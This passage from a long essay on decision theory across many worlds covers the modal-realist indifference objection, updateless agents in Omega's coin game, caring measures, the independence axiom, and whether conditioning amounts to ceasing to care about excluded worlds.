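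But the limit is extremely loose. If someone's weights take a million bits to describe, the universal weighting can give the world they care about most up to 2^1,000,000 times less weight than they do. Dai was wary of using simplicity as a standard and thought it might distract from finding the right weights.

That leaves most of the choice to moral judgement. Matolcsi would like other people to apply his framework to puzzles he has not discussed, to see whether they reach the same conclusions. He expects they would if they thought deeply enough, though he is not sure. Agreement would be some evidence that they were not inventing weights to suit each puzzle, but they might agree only because they had similar tastes.

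## Whether choices matter if every outcome happens

Garrabrant and Matolcsi divide their care differently, but both assume that their choices matter. This is open to doubt if all possible worlds exist, because whatever an agent chooses, some world will contain the outcome it tried to prevent.

### The argument for indifference

The argument has three premises.

1. Every possible outcome occurs somewhere.
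2. My choice does not change which outcomes occur.
3. Only which outcomes occur matters.

The argument is that every outcome occurs anyway, so no choice can add or remove one, and therefore my choice does not matter.

Philosophers developed the argument as an objection to David Lewis's modal realism. Lewis held that for every way a world could be, there is a world that is that way, and that all these worlds are as real as ours. On his view, "actual" works like "here", so the inhabitants of each world use it to refer to their own. He also held that people live in only one world but have counterparts in others who resemble them. Nautilus' *Evil Triumphs in These Multiverses, and God Is Powerless* traces Tegmark's multiverse to this doctrine rather than to quantum mechanics.

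Robert Adams raised the objection in *Theories of Actuality* (1974). He asked why it would be wrong to bring about an evil in this world if it would otherwise occur in another. He doubted that Lewis could give an ethically satisfying answer. Adams thought that our disapproval of doing evil reflects a belief that the actual world has a special status beyond being the one we live in.

Science fiction writers had raised the same worry earlier. In Larry Niven's story "All the Myriad Ways" (1968, according to the University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction*), a company discovers how to travel between branching universes, and a detective investigates a wave of senseless suicides and crimes. He finds that people no longer see any reason to choose one thing over another. In Greg Egan's "Singleton" (2002), a couple raise an artificial child whose processor is isolated from its surroundings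 while she decides, so that she makes each choice in only one way.

### Caring about one's own world

Lewis (1986), in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, discusses Niven's story in a section titled "A Road to Indifference?". He agrees that the total of good and evil across all worlds is the same whatever anyone does, but he denies premise 3. Someone who wants to live wants to survive herself, not just for survival to happen somewhere. Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, compares her to someone who wants to win a lottery and is not consoled by knowing that somebody will.

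Lewis says much the same about morality. A good person wants to avoid causing harm, and she cares about her worldmates, the people who share her world. He thinks modal realism is a problem only for especially pure utilitarians, who want to maximise the total good no matter who gets it or where.

Cresswell finds this a strange claim about morality. People sometimes respond to poverty abroad by saying that we are responsible for our own, but others reject that response, and a theory of possibility should not settle the matter. Alexander Pruss, in *Possible Worlds* (2001), objects that Lewis makes too much of who does the rescuing. Suppose a dictator is about to execute Smith, a stranger, and an email from me would free him. If I don't send it, my counterpart in a matching world will send one and save Smith's counterpart. Lewis can say that I should want to be the cause of a rescue, but Pruss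 points out that people who want a stranger to live usually don't mind who saves him.

Pruss does defend Lewis against a more extreme objection from the philosopher Richard Gale. Gale argues that if I murder Smith, my counterpart doesn't, so I seem to have nobly sacrificed my own virtue to preserve somebody else's. Pruss answers with a case set in one world. A tyrant orders a prisoner to kill another prisoner. If the prisoner refuses, the tyrant will make the same demand of 999 more, executing each one who refuses. Many people think the prisoner must still refuse, even though somebody else will probably give in.

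Lewis's reply amounts to a caring measure that gives a weight of 1 to one's own world and 0 to all others. An updateless agent cannot use this measure, because when it pays Omega on seeing tails, it gives up money in its own world to benefit a world where the coin fell heads.

### Two drowning children

Mark Heller made this objection in *The Immorality of Modal Realism* (2003). As Cresswell retells his example, Roz is on Earth and can save a drowning child called Righty, while Lisa is on a distant planet and can save one called Lefty. Each woman's choice depends on the spin of an electron in her brain, and the laws of nature ensure that the two electrons always have opposite spins. So if Roz saves Righty, Lefty drowns, and if she doesn't, Righty drowns and Lisa saves Lefty.

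Heller thinks Roz may have no clear obligation to save Righty. He argues that modal realism would put all of us in her position, because whatever we don't do, some counterpart does. Since anyone who can easily save a drowning child is plainly obligated to, he concludes that modal realism is false.

Cresswell accepts nearly everything Heller says about Roz but denies that modal realism is like her case. Lewis offered his worlds as an account of what "possible" means. "My counterpart saves the child" therefore means only that I could have saved the child, which makes my failure worse. On this reading, premise 1 means only that everything possible is possible, and no conclusion about indifference follows from that.

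This is a good defence of Lewis, but it doesn't help anyone who believes in quantum branches or Tegmark's multiverse. Both are claims about what exists, and Cresswell concedes that if the other worlds were disconnected parts of actuality, the argument would have the moral consequences Heller says it has.

Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, attacks premise 2 instead. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Causal decision theory says to take both, because your choice can't affect what is already in the closed box. Hill thinks your counterpart's behaviour is like the contents of the closed box, because you can predict it from your own choice but you don't cause it.

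| | Counterpart saves a child | Counterpart lets a child drown |
|---|---|---|
| You save a child | Two saved | One saved, one drowned |
| You let a child drown | One saved, one drowned | Two drowned |

Saving the child in front of you adds a survivor, whatever your counterpart does. Heller had already argued that if an outcome is inevitable, it doesn't matter what makes it so. Hill replies that people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, including Lewis, have already rejected this. Hill has no settled view on the problem, so the defence is conditional on two-boxing being right.

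The defence is again of little use to an updateless agent, which takes only the closed box. The predictor's forecast depends on the agent's policy, so a policy of taking one box is worth a million dollars and one of taking both is worth a thousand.

### Changing the weights

Suppose Eva sees a man caught in a current. If she swims out, he will survive in branches with a total Born weight of 0.9 and drown in branches with a total of 0.1. If she stays ashore, the weights are reversed. He survives in some branches and drowns in others whatever she does, so her choice doesn't change which outcomes happen.

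If his survival is worth 1 and his death 0, swimming out is worth 0.9 and staying ashore 0.1. Eva should swim unless the downside for her is greater than 0.8 of the value she places on his life. Someone who gives this reply accepts premises 1 and 2 but denies premise 3, because they think an outcome's weight also matters. Someone who believed in a single world, and gave the man a 90 per cent chance of survival with Eva's help and 10 per cent without it, would do the same calculation and wouldn't think the rescue pointless just because he might drown anyway.

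Niven's characters overlook that a choice may change how much weight each branch has. One of them, looking down from a roof, thinks that if he goes inside, other versions of him will jump, and that if he jumps, others will go inside. Both may be true, but if deciding to go inside raises the weight of the branches in which he lives, he has a reason to go inside.

Some people might still be troubled that the drowning occurs at all. According to *Many Worlds and the Problems of Evil*, the philosopher of religion Emily Qureshi-Hurst holds that some evils are so horrendous that no amount of good can outweigh them. Such evils exist in the many-worlds picture even if their branches have little weight. But an evil that no good can outweigh may still be worse when its branches have more weight, so this view doesn't give Eva a reason to stay ashore.

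The weighted reply works for Eva because her actions affect the weights, but it does not work by itself for a collection of complete histories. If each history has a fixed weight and a fixed value, their weighted total is also fixed, so she cannot improve it. In a passage that sordavie (2004) quotes in *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism*, Lewis makes the similar point that it is futile to want the whole system of worlds to be a certain way, because it could not have been any other way.

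### Control over a mathematical fact

Dai treats worlds as programs, so what happens in many of them depends on what the agent's decision procedure returns. Suppose Eva's procedure takes in what she sees and returns either "swim" or "stay". What it returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, like 7 × 8 = 56, and is the same in every world that runs the procedure on that input. In Garrabrant's dialogue, B claims this kind of power over B's own small piece of mathematics.

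The steps that lead to "swim" are Eva's own weighing of the man's life against the danger, and in that sense she controls the mathematical fact of where they lead. If she had given more weight to staying dry, the answer would have been "stay" everywhere. This control may seem odd, since she can't make 7 × 8 equal 57 and no signal passes from her to the other worlds. Hill quotes a similar case from the philosopher John Leslie, who imagines a perfectly symmetrical universe in which everything he does is matched by a double on the other side. If he wants a bird killed over there, he only has to throw a stone at the one on his own side.

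It is hard to say what would have happened otherwise. If the procedure in fact returns "swim", then supposing it returns "stay" means supposing that a mathematical truth is false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein worked on this problem, and Hill faces a version of it. To say what your counterpart would have done if you had acted differently, Hill has to consider impossible worlds, in which the whole collection of possible worlds is different, and adopt a rule for deciding which of them are most like reality. Eva can deliberate without solving this problem, because she doesn't yet know what she will do and can think through both answers. But without a clear account of such suppositions, we can't say clearly what it means for her to control the result.

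This reply denies premise 2, but less completely than it first appears. Tegmark's multiverse contains worlds whose laws have an exception at that moment, so that someone just like Eva stays ashore whatever the procedure returns. So even if the procedure returns "swim", the history in which she watches the man drown still occurs somewhere. Her choice determines only which history occurs in the world without the exception.

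That matters only if the two worlds have different weights. If the exception takes 30 extra bits to describe, simplicity weighting gives the world that contains it about a billionth of the weight of the ordinary one. When Eva's procedure returns "swim", it puts nearly all of the two worlds' combined weight on the history in which she tries to save him. If she cared about the two worlds equally, she would not care which one contained the rescue. The logical reply therefore works only if the weights are unequal, and the weighted reply depends on the logical one wherever the weights of worlds are fixed.

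### Infinitely many apple trees

Matolcsi asks why anyone should plant an apple tree if the universe already has infinitely many. Infinity plus one is still infinity, so one more tree doesn't change the total.

Counting trees per acre or people per house doesn't solve the problem. In another of his examples, every house in an infinite grid contains three happy people and one unhappy one. This seems better than a grid with one happy person and three unhappy people in each house. But both grids have infinitely many people of each kind, so moving people between houses could turn either grid into the other without making anyone happier or sadder.

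Planting the single apple tree makes one place better and nowhere worse, which is a good reason to plant it even if the total value stays infinite. An updateless agent rarely has such an easy choice, because its policy applies wherever its decision procedure runs. A policy of carrying an umbrella on cloudy mornings helps in infinitely many worlds where it rains and is a nuisance in infinitely many where it doesn't. Subtracting the total inconvenience from the total benefit gives infinity minus infinity, which has no definite value.

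If the weights sum to 1, the agent can compare benefits and costs using the total weights of the rainy and dry worlds. The values also have to be limited, because enormous values can cancel out tiny weights. If every world's value is between −100 and 100, the weighted total is too. If a single world contains infinitely many trees, the agent also needs weights for the places within it, which UDASSA provides.

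Matolcsi argues that people who believe in only one world need weights too. They have infinitely many hypotheses about whether it will rain, including one in which a hippo drinks all the water first and another in which a giraffe does. An umbrella helps under infinitely many of these hypotheses and is useless under infinitely many others, so they can't decide whether to take one by counting hypotheses. They can't ignore infinite universes either, because if they give one even 1 per cent credence, it will overwhelm everything finite in a naive expected value calculation.

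### Whether chosen weights can make anything matter

A finite measure lets Eva compare her options, but it doesn't explain why she should care which is better. On the caring reading, a weight of 0.9 on the branches where the man survives means that nine tenths of her care goes to what happens in them. If she says rescuing him matters because it raises this weight, she is already assuming that something matters to her. Someone who cared about nothing could accept the arithmetic and still not try to rescue him.

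Believers in reality fluid are not much better off. They can say that swimming out makes the man's survival more real, but they still have to assume that it is better for good things to be more real.

However, the argument for indifference is meant to show people who do care that the other worlds make their concern pointless. It depends on premise 3, but people who care how much weight a good outcome has do not accept that premise. Eva can therefore reject the argument without first proving that anything matters.

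But she could also use her freedom to choose the weights as an excuse. If she gave no weight to the branches in which the man drowns, staying ashore would be no worse by her own measure than trying to save him, though he would still drown in the same branches as before. She would be deceiving herself if the weights were beliefs about his chances. If they instead measure how much she cares about each branch, she has made no factual mistake, and a critic has to say that she ought to care about him.

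## Adding up value across worlds that coexist

The updateless rule adds up weighted values across worlds, as Eva did across branches. A standard argument supports adding when only one of the worlds is real, but it does not apply to worlds that all exist. An agent that believes in Tegmark's multiverse therefore needs some other reason to add.

### The independence axiom

The argument starts from a few axioms about preferences between gambles. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms ranks gambles by expected utility. The most disputed one is the independence axiom, which Dai discusses in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). It applies to pairs of gambles where one gives A with probability p, the other gives B with probability p, and both give C otherwise. The axiom requires you to prefer the first gamble exactly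 when you prefer A to B, because both gambles give C with the same probability and so C should make no difference.

Many people violate this axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) goes through the best-known case, the Allais paradox, in which people make two choices between prizes in euros.

| Option | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
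| First choice, risky | 1 million | 5 million | 0 |
| Second choice, safe | 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Second choice, risky | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

Most people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. But the two choices differ only in the 89% column, and within each choice, both options give the same prize in that column.

The usual defence of the axiom is that what you want in one possible world should not depend on what happens in another. Dai asks, "Why should it, if only one possible world is actual?" Your choice makes no difference if the 89% event happens, and if it doesn't, the prize in that column is not part of the actual world.

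Now suppose the columns are a hundred branches of equal weight. In the first choice, the risky option leaves one successor with nothing while the other 99 are millionaires. In the second, 89 successors get nothing under the safer option and 90 under the risky one. Someone who minds a single successor being left out can reasonably choose as most people do. She is comparing people who all exist, so the usual defence gives her no reason to choose differently.

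In Dai's own example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you both wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a working vaccine, so if you don't know which one works, you should press C. Getting vaccine A has no fixed value here, because it is worth more if your counterpart gets B than if your counterpart also gets A.

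A more practical defence of the axiom is that people who violate it may change their minds as a gamble unfolds, and a trader could charge them for each change. *On The Independence Axiom* replies that the trader gets nothing from people who adopt a plan and stick to it, as an updateless agent always does. The post also quotes a 2022 comment in which Garrabrant called expected utility maximisation a mistake. He said that every argument he knew for it assumed that agents stop caring about the worlds their observations rule out.

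But an agent can keep caring about those worlds and still add up their value. Dai distinguishes two ways separate places can interact. What you do in one may affect the other, or your preferences about one may depend on what happens in the other. Omega's game is like the first, and the updateless rule handles it while adding up value across worlds. Only the second kind, as in the vaccine case, makes adding a problem.

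### Three policies for two worlds

Suppose that two worlds, East and West, both exist. An agent sees the same three buttons in each, so it must press the same one in both.

| Button | Value in East | Value in West |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 10 |
| Third | 4 | 4 |

If East has weight m, the buttons are worth 10m, 10(1 − m) and 4. Whatever m is, one of the first two is worth at least 5, so the third is never the best choice.

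Fiona dislikes inequality between worlds, so she gives three quarters of the weight to whichever world does worse and a quarter to whichever does better. The first two buttons are each worth 0.75 · 0 + 0.25 · 10 = 2.5 to her and the third is worth 4, so she presses the third.

She could instead toss a coin in each world and press the first button on heads and the second on tails. Each world would then have an expected value of 5, which is better than 4. Whether this should satisfy her depends on the coins. If they are ordinary and independent, there are four equally likely results: both worlds get 10, only East does, only West does, or neither does. Fiona values these at 10, 2.5, 2.5 and 0, an average of 3.75, so she still prefers the third button.

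If the coins are quantum, each world splits into two branches of equal weight, one with 10 and one with 0, so the average in each world is certain to be 5. Fiona should toss the coins if she cares about inequality between those averages. If she cares about inequality between branches, tossing the coins only moves the inequality inside each world, where half the branches still get 0.

David Papineau and Thomas Rowe think this difference between coins matters. In *The MWI and Distributive Justice* (2023), they imagine that Ann and Bill are both ill, with 6 and 4 units of pain, and that there is one dose of a drug. Giving it to Ann relieves 6 units. A lottery that gives her a 60 per cent chance and Bill 40 per cent relieves 0.6 · 6 + 0.4 · 4 = 5.2 on average. They see no point in holding an ordinary lottery, because a chance of relief is worth nothing to Bill if he loses. But a quantum lottery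 gives real relief to successors of both, and they think this gain in fairness can be worth the loss of 0.8. Someone who compares people within each branch will find this less convincing, since in every branch one of the two gets nothing.

### Many real successors

In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Price uses a thought experiment to develop his objection to Deutsch, Wallace and Greaves, which concerns how goods are distributed among successors. He imagines losing a leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. Surgeons offer to copy his other leg and attach the copy, and he accepts the small risk that the operation will leave him with no legs. Then he learns that they will instead copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. This bothers him much more than the risk did, and hearing that the other ward is in a branch with very little weight doesn't reassure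 him.

Before an ordinary operation, Price can mostly ignore the version of himself who comes out with no legs, because he is confident that no such person will exist. He can't say this about a successor in another branch, whose pain is "real pain, despite its weight". Ordinary choice under uncertainty therefore has nothing that corresponds to treating successors fairly. Price adds that the rule of maximising a Born-weighted sum is a preference about the whole collection of branches. Rationality governs how people act on their preferences, but he doesn't think it can require them to have this one.

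Greaves replied at a conference in 2007 that problems of fairness arise between different people, whereas everyone who benefits from Dora's choice is Dora. Price answered that what matters in decision theory is what the person choosing cares about now, not who receives the benefits. Suppose a man is arranging the future of a group of children and cares about them all equally. If he learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them, he may start to favour that child, but rationality doesn't require it. Greaves's reply wouldn't help Dai anyway, because Dai's agent also cares about worlds in which it has no successors.

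According to Papineau and Rowe, Wallace replies that Price's concern may be reasonable but is no reason to give up the Born weights. If a few days on a beach do not justify one successor's death in a plane crash, Price can value the holiday less relative to the death. Wallace also points out that no choice of weights would treat all successors equally unless the agent avoided every risk.

This works for Fiona's buttons if we replace each value by its square root, so that 10 becomes about 3.16 and 4 becomes 2. With equal weights, the first two buttons are now worth 1.58 each and the third is worth 2, so the third now has the highest weighted sum. The apparent dislike of inequality may only mean that each extra unit matters less in a world that already has plenty.

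Another of Price's examples is hard to treat this way. A parent can leave 1,000 dollars to each of seven children, or 1,100 to six of them and 1,000 to the seventh. Nobody does worse under the second will and six do better, yet many people would think it unjust. If 1,100 dollars is worth more to a child than 1,000, any sum with one positively weighted term per child is higher under the second will. One could count 1,000 dollars as a worse inheritance when a child's siblings get more, but then each child's term depends on what the others get.

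### Harsanyi's theorem applied to worlds

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups that also applies to worlds. If a group and all its members rank gambles by expected utility, and the group follows its members whenever they all agree, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The members don't have to be people. Let them be East and West, and suppose that an agent which cares equally about both is indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10), writing East's value first. If it ranks gambles by expected utility, it must prefer the first button to the third:

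1. A single ordinary coin will decide for both worlds between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The agent is indifferent between the two results, so it is also indifferent between the toss and (10, 0).
2. For each world taken alone, the toss is as good as a certain 5. The agent is therefore indifferent between the toss and (5, 5).
3. So (10, 0) is as good as (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4).

Step 1 applies the independence axiom only to an ordinary coin with one actual result, so the usual defence of the axiom still works even though East and West both exist. Fiona has to reject step 2. She can say that the toss is certain to leave one world with nothing, while (5, 5) gives something to both, and that this difference can't be seen by looking at each world alone. Whether she is right depends on whether anything matters besides how well each world does by its own standards.

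Some agents can also reject step 1. If both results of the coin occur somewhere, the toss is no longer a gamble with one actual result, so the usual defence of independence doesn't apply there either.

### Weights without beliefs

Harsanyi assumed that the group already maximises expected utility. The complete class theorem from statistics, which Demski explains in *Complete Class* (2018), starts from the weaker assumption that a policy is efficient. A policy is efficient if no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. If there are finitely many worlds and actions, and the agent can randomise, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of its values in the different worlds.

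With two worlds, the proof can be drawn on a graph. Each policy is a point, with its value in East on the horizontal axis and its value in West on the vertical axis. The agent can reach any point on the straight line between two policies by randomising between them, so the reachable points form a region with no dents. If a policy is efficient, none of these points is above and to the right of it. Some straight line through the policy's point then has the whole region on or below it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

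Suppose the region's outer edge is a quarter circle of radius 10. The point (6, 8) lies on it, and the tangent there is 6x + 8y = 100. The weights are in the ratio 6 to 8, so East gets 3/7 and West gets 4/7.

Demski illustrates the theorem with three actions worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two worlds. An even mixture of the last two gives 5.5 in each world, so the first is not efficient, and no weighting of the worlds makes it the best choice. Fiona's third button is inefficient for the same reason, because tossing a coin between the other two gives (5, 5).

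The proof does not depend on how likely each world is. If an agent never passes up a change that would make some world better and none worse, it will act as if it gave the worlds weights, whatever it believes and whether one world exists or all of them do. Demski notes that the worlds could be replaced with people, and the weights would then show how much each person counts in a collective decision. This fits the caring interpretation, since nobody would mistake those weights for beliefs.

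But the argument assumes that a world's value under a random policy is the average of its values under each result. If Fiona counts the results of a quantum coin as separate places, the third button gives (4, 4, 4, 4) and the coin gives (10, 0, 0, 10). Neither option is at least as good as the other in every place, so the third button is efficient again. Demski places the coins inside the worlds to avoid assuming probabilities from the start. To get numerical utilities, he then uses a theorem by Marcus Pivato that assumes preferences are separable, which Fiona would not accept.

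Commenters found two other limits. The first is that some of the weights may be zero. A forecaster who always gives heads a probability of zero gets the best possible score on tails, so no other policy beats his in both worlds. But his policy maximises a weighted sum only if heads has zero weight. Demski agreed and corrected the post.

The other commenter objected that the weights may only rationalise a choice the agent made in some other way. For example, an agent might maximise the product of the two worlds' values, a rule that John Nash proposed for bargaining. If its options lie on the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), it picks (5, 5), which fits weights of 1/2 and 1/2. If they lie on the line from (20, 0) to (0, 5), it picks (10, 2.5), which fits weights of 1/5 and 4/5. The weights have changed with the agent's options, even though its attitude to each world has stayed the same. Demski basically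 agreed with this objection too.

An updateless agent chooses a policy only once, so it never faces a second set of options that would reveal a change in the weights it gives to worlds. But if those weights would have been different with other options, they don't measure how much the agent cares about each world. Efficiency alone does not guarantee that the weights stay fixed when the options change.

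### One utility function for all the worlds

A caring measure needs a separable value function, which is a sum of terms that each depend on what happens in only one world. The updateless formula is separable if U(w, p) depends only on what happens in w under the policy p. Fiona's value function is not separable, because East's weight depends on how well West is doing.

Separable preferences can still be nosy. A nosy preference is one about what happens in worlds other than the one in which somebody holds it. A commenter on *Complete Class* imagined looking at a mathematical universe whose inhabitants had decided that torture was good, and hoping that a cosmic ray would reverse an agent's values there. This wish is nosy, but it can be a separate term in a sum. B's concern for the creatures in the Game of Life was nosy in the same way. (Demski was asking about nosy preferences because they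 may cause trouble for machines that learn what to value.)

In the comments on *Complete Class*, Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, proposes giving agents no probabilities, only a utility function over combined outcomes, each of which specifies what happens in every possible world. Fiona then needs no special rule, because she assigns more utility to (4, 4) than to (10, 0). Dai had allowed for this in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where the most general utility function takes the histories of all the programs together as input. On Slepnev's view, a caring measure is just a convenient way to describe preferences that happen to be separable.

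Slepnev does use weights when agents merge, but they apply to the agents and not to the worlds. He says that if two agents have utility functions U and V over combined outcomes, any efficient merger behaves like an agent with the utility function aU + bV, and nothing in the theory determines a and b. Demski answered that the justification still seems to rest on arguments about efficiency, whether one speaks of probabilities, a caring measure or plain utility.

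Slepnev's agent can also maximise expected utility, by averaging the utilities of the combined outcomes a policy might lead to. So even if the theorem *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (posted in April 2026) holds, such agents need not add up value world by world.

The drawback of a utility function over combined outcomes is that an agent may have to specify many more utilities. With 20 worlds and two possible outcomes in each, a separable agent needs 40 utilities and 20 weights, while this agent may need 2²⁰ utilities, which is over a million. It may also be unable to decide what to do in one world without knowing how well off the others are. For example, Fiona would give up two units in West to gain one in East if East is much worse off, but not if East is much better off.

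### Whether a second copy is worth as much as the first

Separability also fails if identical copies have diminishing value. Suppose a computer gives a simulated person a perfect day, then runs the same program again with the same input. Many people feel the second run adds little. If the first run is worth 10 and the second 5, then a perfect day in East adds 10 when West has no copy of it and only 5 when West does.

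The person living through the second run might disagree, since that day feels exactly as good as the first. The discount is even harder to accept for suffering, because an animal in pain is no better off if another animal somewhere is in exactly the same pain. It is also hard to say what counts as a copy. In a long series of days, each day could be imperceptibly different from the one before, even though the first and last have almost nothing in common. A sudden drop in value anywhere in the series would be arbitrary, so the discount would have to vary gradually with how similar the days are.

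A steep discount across worlds would also bring back the argument for indifference. If only the first copy of a good thing counted, Eva would have no reason to swim out, because the man survives in some branch whatever she does. She would also have little reason to refuse quantum Russian roulette, in which a player dies in most branches and wins a prize in the rest. Price lists playing it among the policies that might appeal to someone who considers the branches as a group, since it trades quantity for quality. But believing in the branches does not seem to make many people want to play.

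If repetition matters only within a single world, as Garrabrant suspects, these problems would not arise. Each world's utility could reward variety inside that world, and the agent could still add across worlds. But value would then depend heavily on where one world ends and another begins. Two identical perfect days in distant galaxies of one world would be worth 15 in total, while the same two days in separate worlds would be worth 10 each. If physicists then discovered that the two worlds were remote regions of a single one, the second day's value would fall from 10 to 5, though the day itself had not changed.

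## Conditioning as ceasing to care about excluded worlds

As in the urn example, an agent that adds up value world by world usually makes the same choices whether or not it conditions on what it sees. This holds whenever its action after one observation doesn't affect worlds where it observes something else.

### When updating changes no choice

Suppose the agent makes one observation in each world, and let o(w) be the observation it makes in w. If a policy p affects w only through the action it prescribes for that observation, the value of w under p is u(w, p(o(w))), and the updateless sum becomes

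Σ m(w) · u(w, p(o(w))).

Now group the worlds by observation. The worlds in which the agent sees x contribute

S(x) = Σ m(w) · u(w, p(x)),

where the sum runs over those worlds only. The one part of the policy that appears in S(x) is p(x), the action after seeing x. The agent can therefore maximise the whole sum by maximising each S(x) separately, and when it sees x it can ignore every other group. If M(x) is the total prior weight of the worlds where it sees x, then S(x)/M(x) is the expected utility after conditioning on x. M(x) is the same for every action, so dividing by it doesn't change which action is best.

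For example, a farmer named Gina can harvest today or wait for a bigger crop, which a storm would destroy. She checks a barometer first.

| World | Prior weight | Harvest today | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer falling, storm | 0.3 | 6 | 0 |
| Barometer falling, dry | 0.1 | 6 | 10 |
| Barometer steady, storm | 0.1 | 6 | 0 |
| Barometer steady, dry | 0.5 | 6 | 10 |

In the two worlds where the barometer falls, harvesting contributes 0.4 · 6 = 2.4 to the sum and waiting contributes 0.1 · 10 = 1. In the other two, harvesting contributes 3.6 and waiting contributes 5. The best policy is to harvest if the barometer is falling and wait if it is steady, for a total of 7.4. If Gina sees it falling and conditions, a storm has a weight of 3/4, harvesting is worth 6 and waiting is worth 2.5. Conditioning divides both earlier values, 2.4 and 1, by 0.4, so she harvests whether or not she conditions.

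It matters that conditioning preserves the ratios between the remaining weights. If a falling barometer made Gina care six times as much about dry worlds, their weight in her calculation would rise from 0.1 to 0.6, while the weight of stormy worlds stayed at 0.3. Waiting would then be worth 6 and harvesting 5.4. She would wait whatever the barometer showed, a policy worth only 6 by her original weights.

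Economists call a person dynamically consistent if, after learning something, she still wants to do what she would have planned for that case. Hanany and Klibanoff describe dynamic consistency as the primary justification for Bayesian updating. It is a reason to stick to a plan, and it applies equally well if the weights measure caring. But it does not support conditioning in Omega's game, where an agent that conditions abandons the plan it would have made.

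### Three reasons to ignore a world

When Gina sees the barometer falling, she can ignore the worlds where it is steady. One explanation is that she has learned that those worlds are not actual. Another is that she no longer cares what happens in them, whether or not they exist. A third is that she still cares about them as much as before, but nothing she does now can affect them, so they add the same amount to the value of harvesting and of waiting.

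Her choice is the same on all three explanations, but an agent's choice in Omega's game depends on which explanation applies. An agent will refuse to pay if it ignores the heads world because that world isn't actual, or because it has stopped caring about it. An agent that ignores worlds only when it can't affect them will pay, because its response to the request determines what Omega does on heads. This assumes that an agent can affect what Omega does by being predicted. Causal decision theorists deny that, so they can refuse to pay even if they still care about the heads world.

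Replacing the coin with a quantum measurement that produces heads and tails branches of equal weight distinguishes the two agents that refuse. An agent that sees tails learns which branch it is in, but the heads branch still exists. If the agent cares about the successor in that branch and accepts that its policy determines Omega's prediction, it now has a reason to pay. An agent that stopped caring about that successor when it saw tails has no such reason.

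| Why the agent ignores the heads world | Ordinary coin | Quantum coin |
|---|---|---|
| It is not actual | Refuse | Pay |
| The agent no longer cares about it | Refuse | Refuse |
| The agent cannot affect it | Pay, because here it can | Pay, because here it can |

People who defend updating sometimes mix these explanations. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, starts from the philosopher Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality", which treats a person today and the same person tomorrow as separate decision-makers. They mostly share their values, but they have different evidence, and neither has to carry out the other's plans. If today's self can bind tomorrow's, for instance with a contract, it should. But it can't bind tomorrow's self merely by intending that it will pay, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. A commenter restated this in terms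 of caring, saying that the earlier self cares about its successors in both branches, but the successor who sees tails doesn't care about the other branch.

DiGiovanni's own examples depend more on what a choice can affect. In one, a driver rescues a traveller from the desert because he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach the city. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that the traveller would gladly have rigged a bomb to blow off his own arm if he didn't pay, and asked why he shouldn't just pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni replies with a case in which the traveller's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, meets them in the city, and the driver demands that she burn five dollars. She has no reason to, since her son is already safe.

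The example of the mother shows that caring about an outcome is no reason to give up money for it once it is settled, but the driver never predicted what she would do. If he had offered the lift only because he foresaw that she would burn the money, an updateless agent in her position would burn it. So the comparison works only for someone who already thinks that a past prediction gives the traveller no reason to pay.

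Benya, who wrote about simplicity weighting, once accepted a similar limit on updatelessness. Suppose Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have made the sky green if it had landed the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody was ever in a position to want the deal. In 2010 Benya concluded that one shouldn't pay. By 2014 Benya had reversed this view, arguing that although we would not exist if the sky had turned green, Omega could still have worked out what we would have said. If people who see a blue sky refuse to pay because the green world is ruled out, Omega can predict this in the green world and withhold the reward.

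DiGiovanni thinks cases like this show where updatelessness goes wrong. He accepts that today's self may have a reason to make tomorrow's self updateless, but says no earlier self "floated around in a void" before learning whether it would exist. Without such a self, he thinks, the agent has no earlier plan to keep. Benya's argument relies only on the prediction, so it doesn't require an earlier self.

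### Caring somewhat less

An agent might also keep caring about the worlds its observations exclude, but care less. Dai raised this possibility in a comment in 2014. If the heads world keeps a fraction k of its prior weight after the agent sees tails, paying 100 dollars for a reward of R is worth

k · 1/2 · R − 1/2 · 100,

so the agent pays if k is greater than 100/R. For Nesov's 10,000 dollars, k only has to exceed 0.01. Dai's example has a reward of 101 dollars, for which k must exceed 100/101, or about 0.99. A fully updateless agent still pays, because its prior-weighted total rises by 50 cents. Someone who cares even 2 per cent less about the heads world refuses.

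The usual version of the game is therefore a poor test of updatelessness. Someone who has lost 98 per cent of their concern for the other world might still say they would pay, because the reward there is so large.

Dai also suggested that a person's values might have two parts, an altruistic part that stays updateless and a selfish part that changes with observation. Suppose you value a dollar for a stranger a fifth as much as a dollar for yourself, and after seeing tails you regard the person in the heads world as a stranger. You then pay 100 dollars only if that person gets more than 500. But if the payment comes from a charity and the reward goes to it, and its money matters equally to you in both worlds, you pay for any reward above 100 dollars.

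Caring less has a counterpart in theories of belief. *Non-Bayesian updating* (2008) includes a rule that mixes the Bayesian result with the old prior:

new weight = (1 − κ) · conditioned weight + κ · prior weight.

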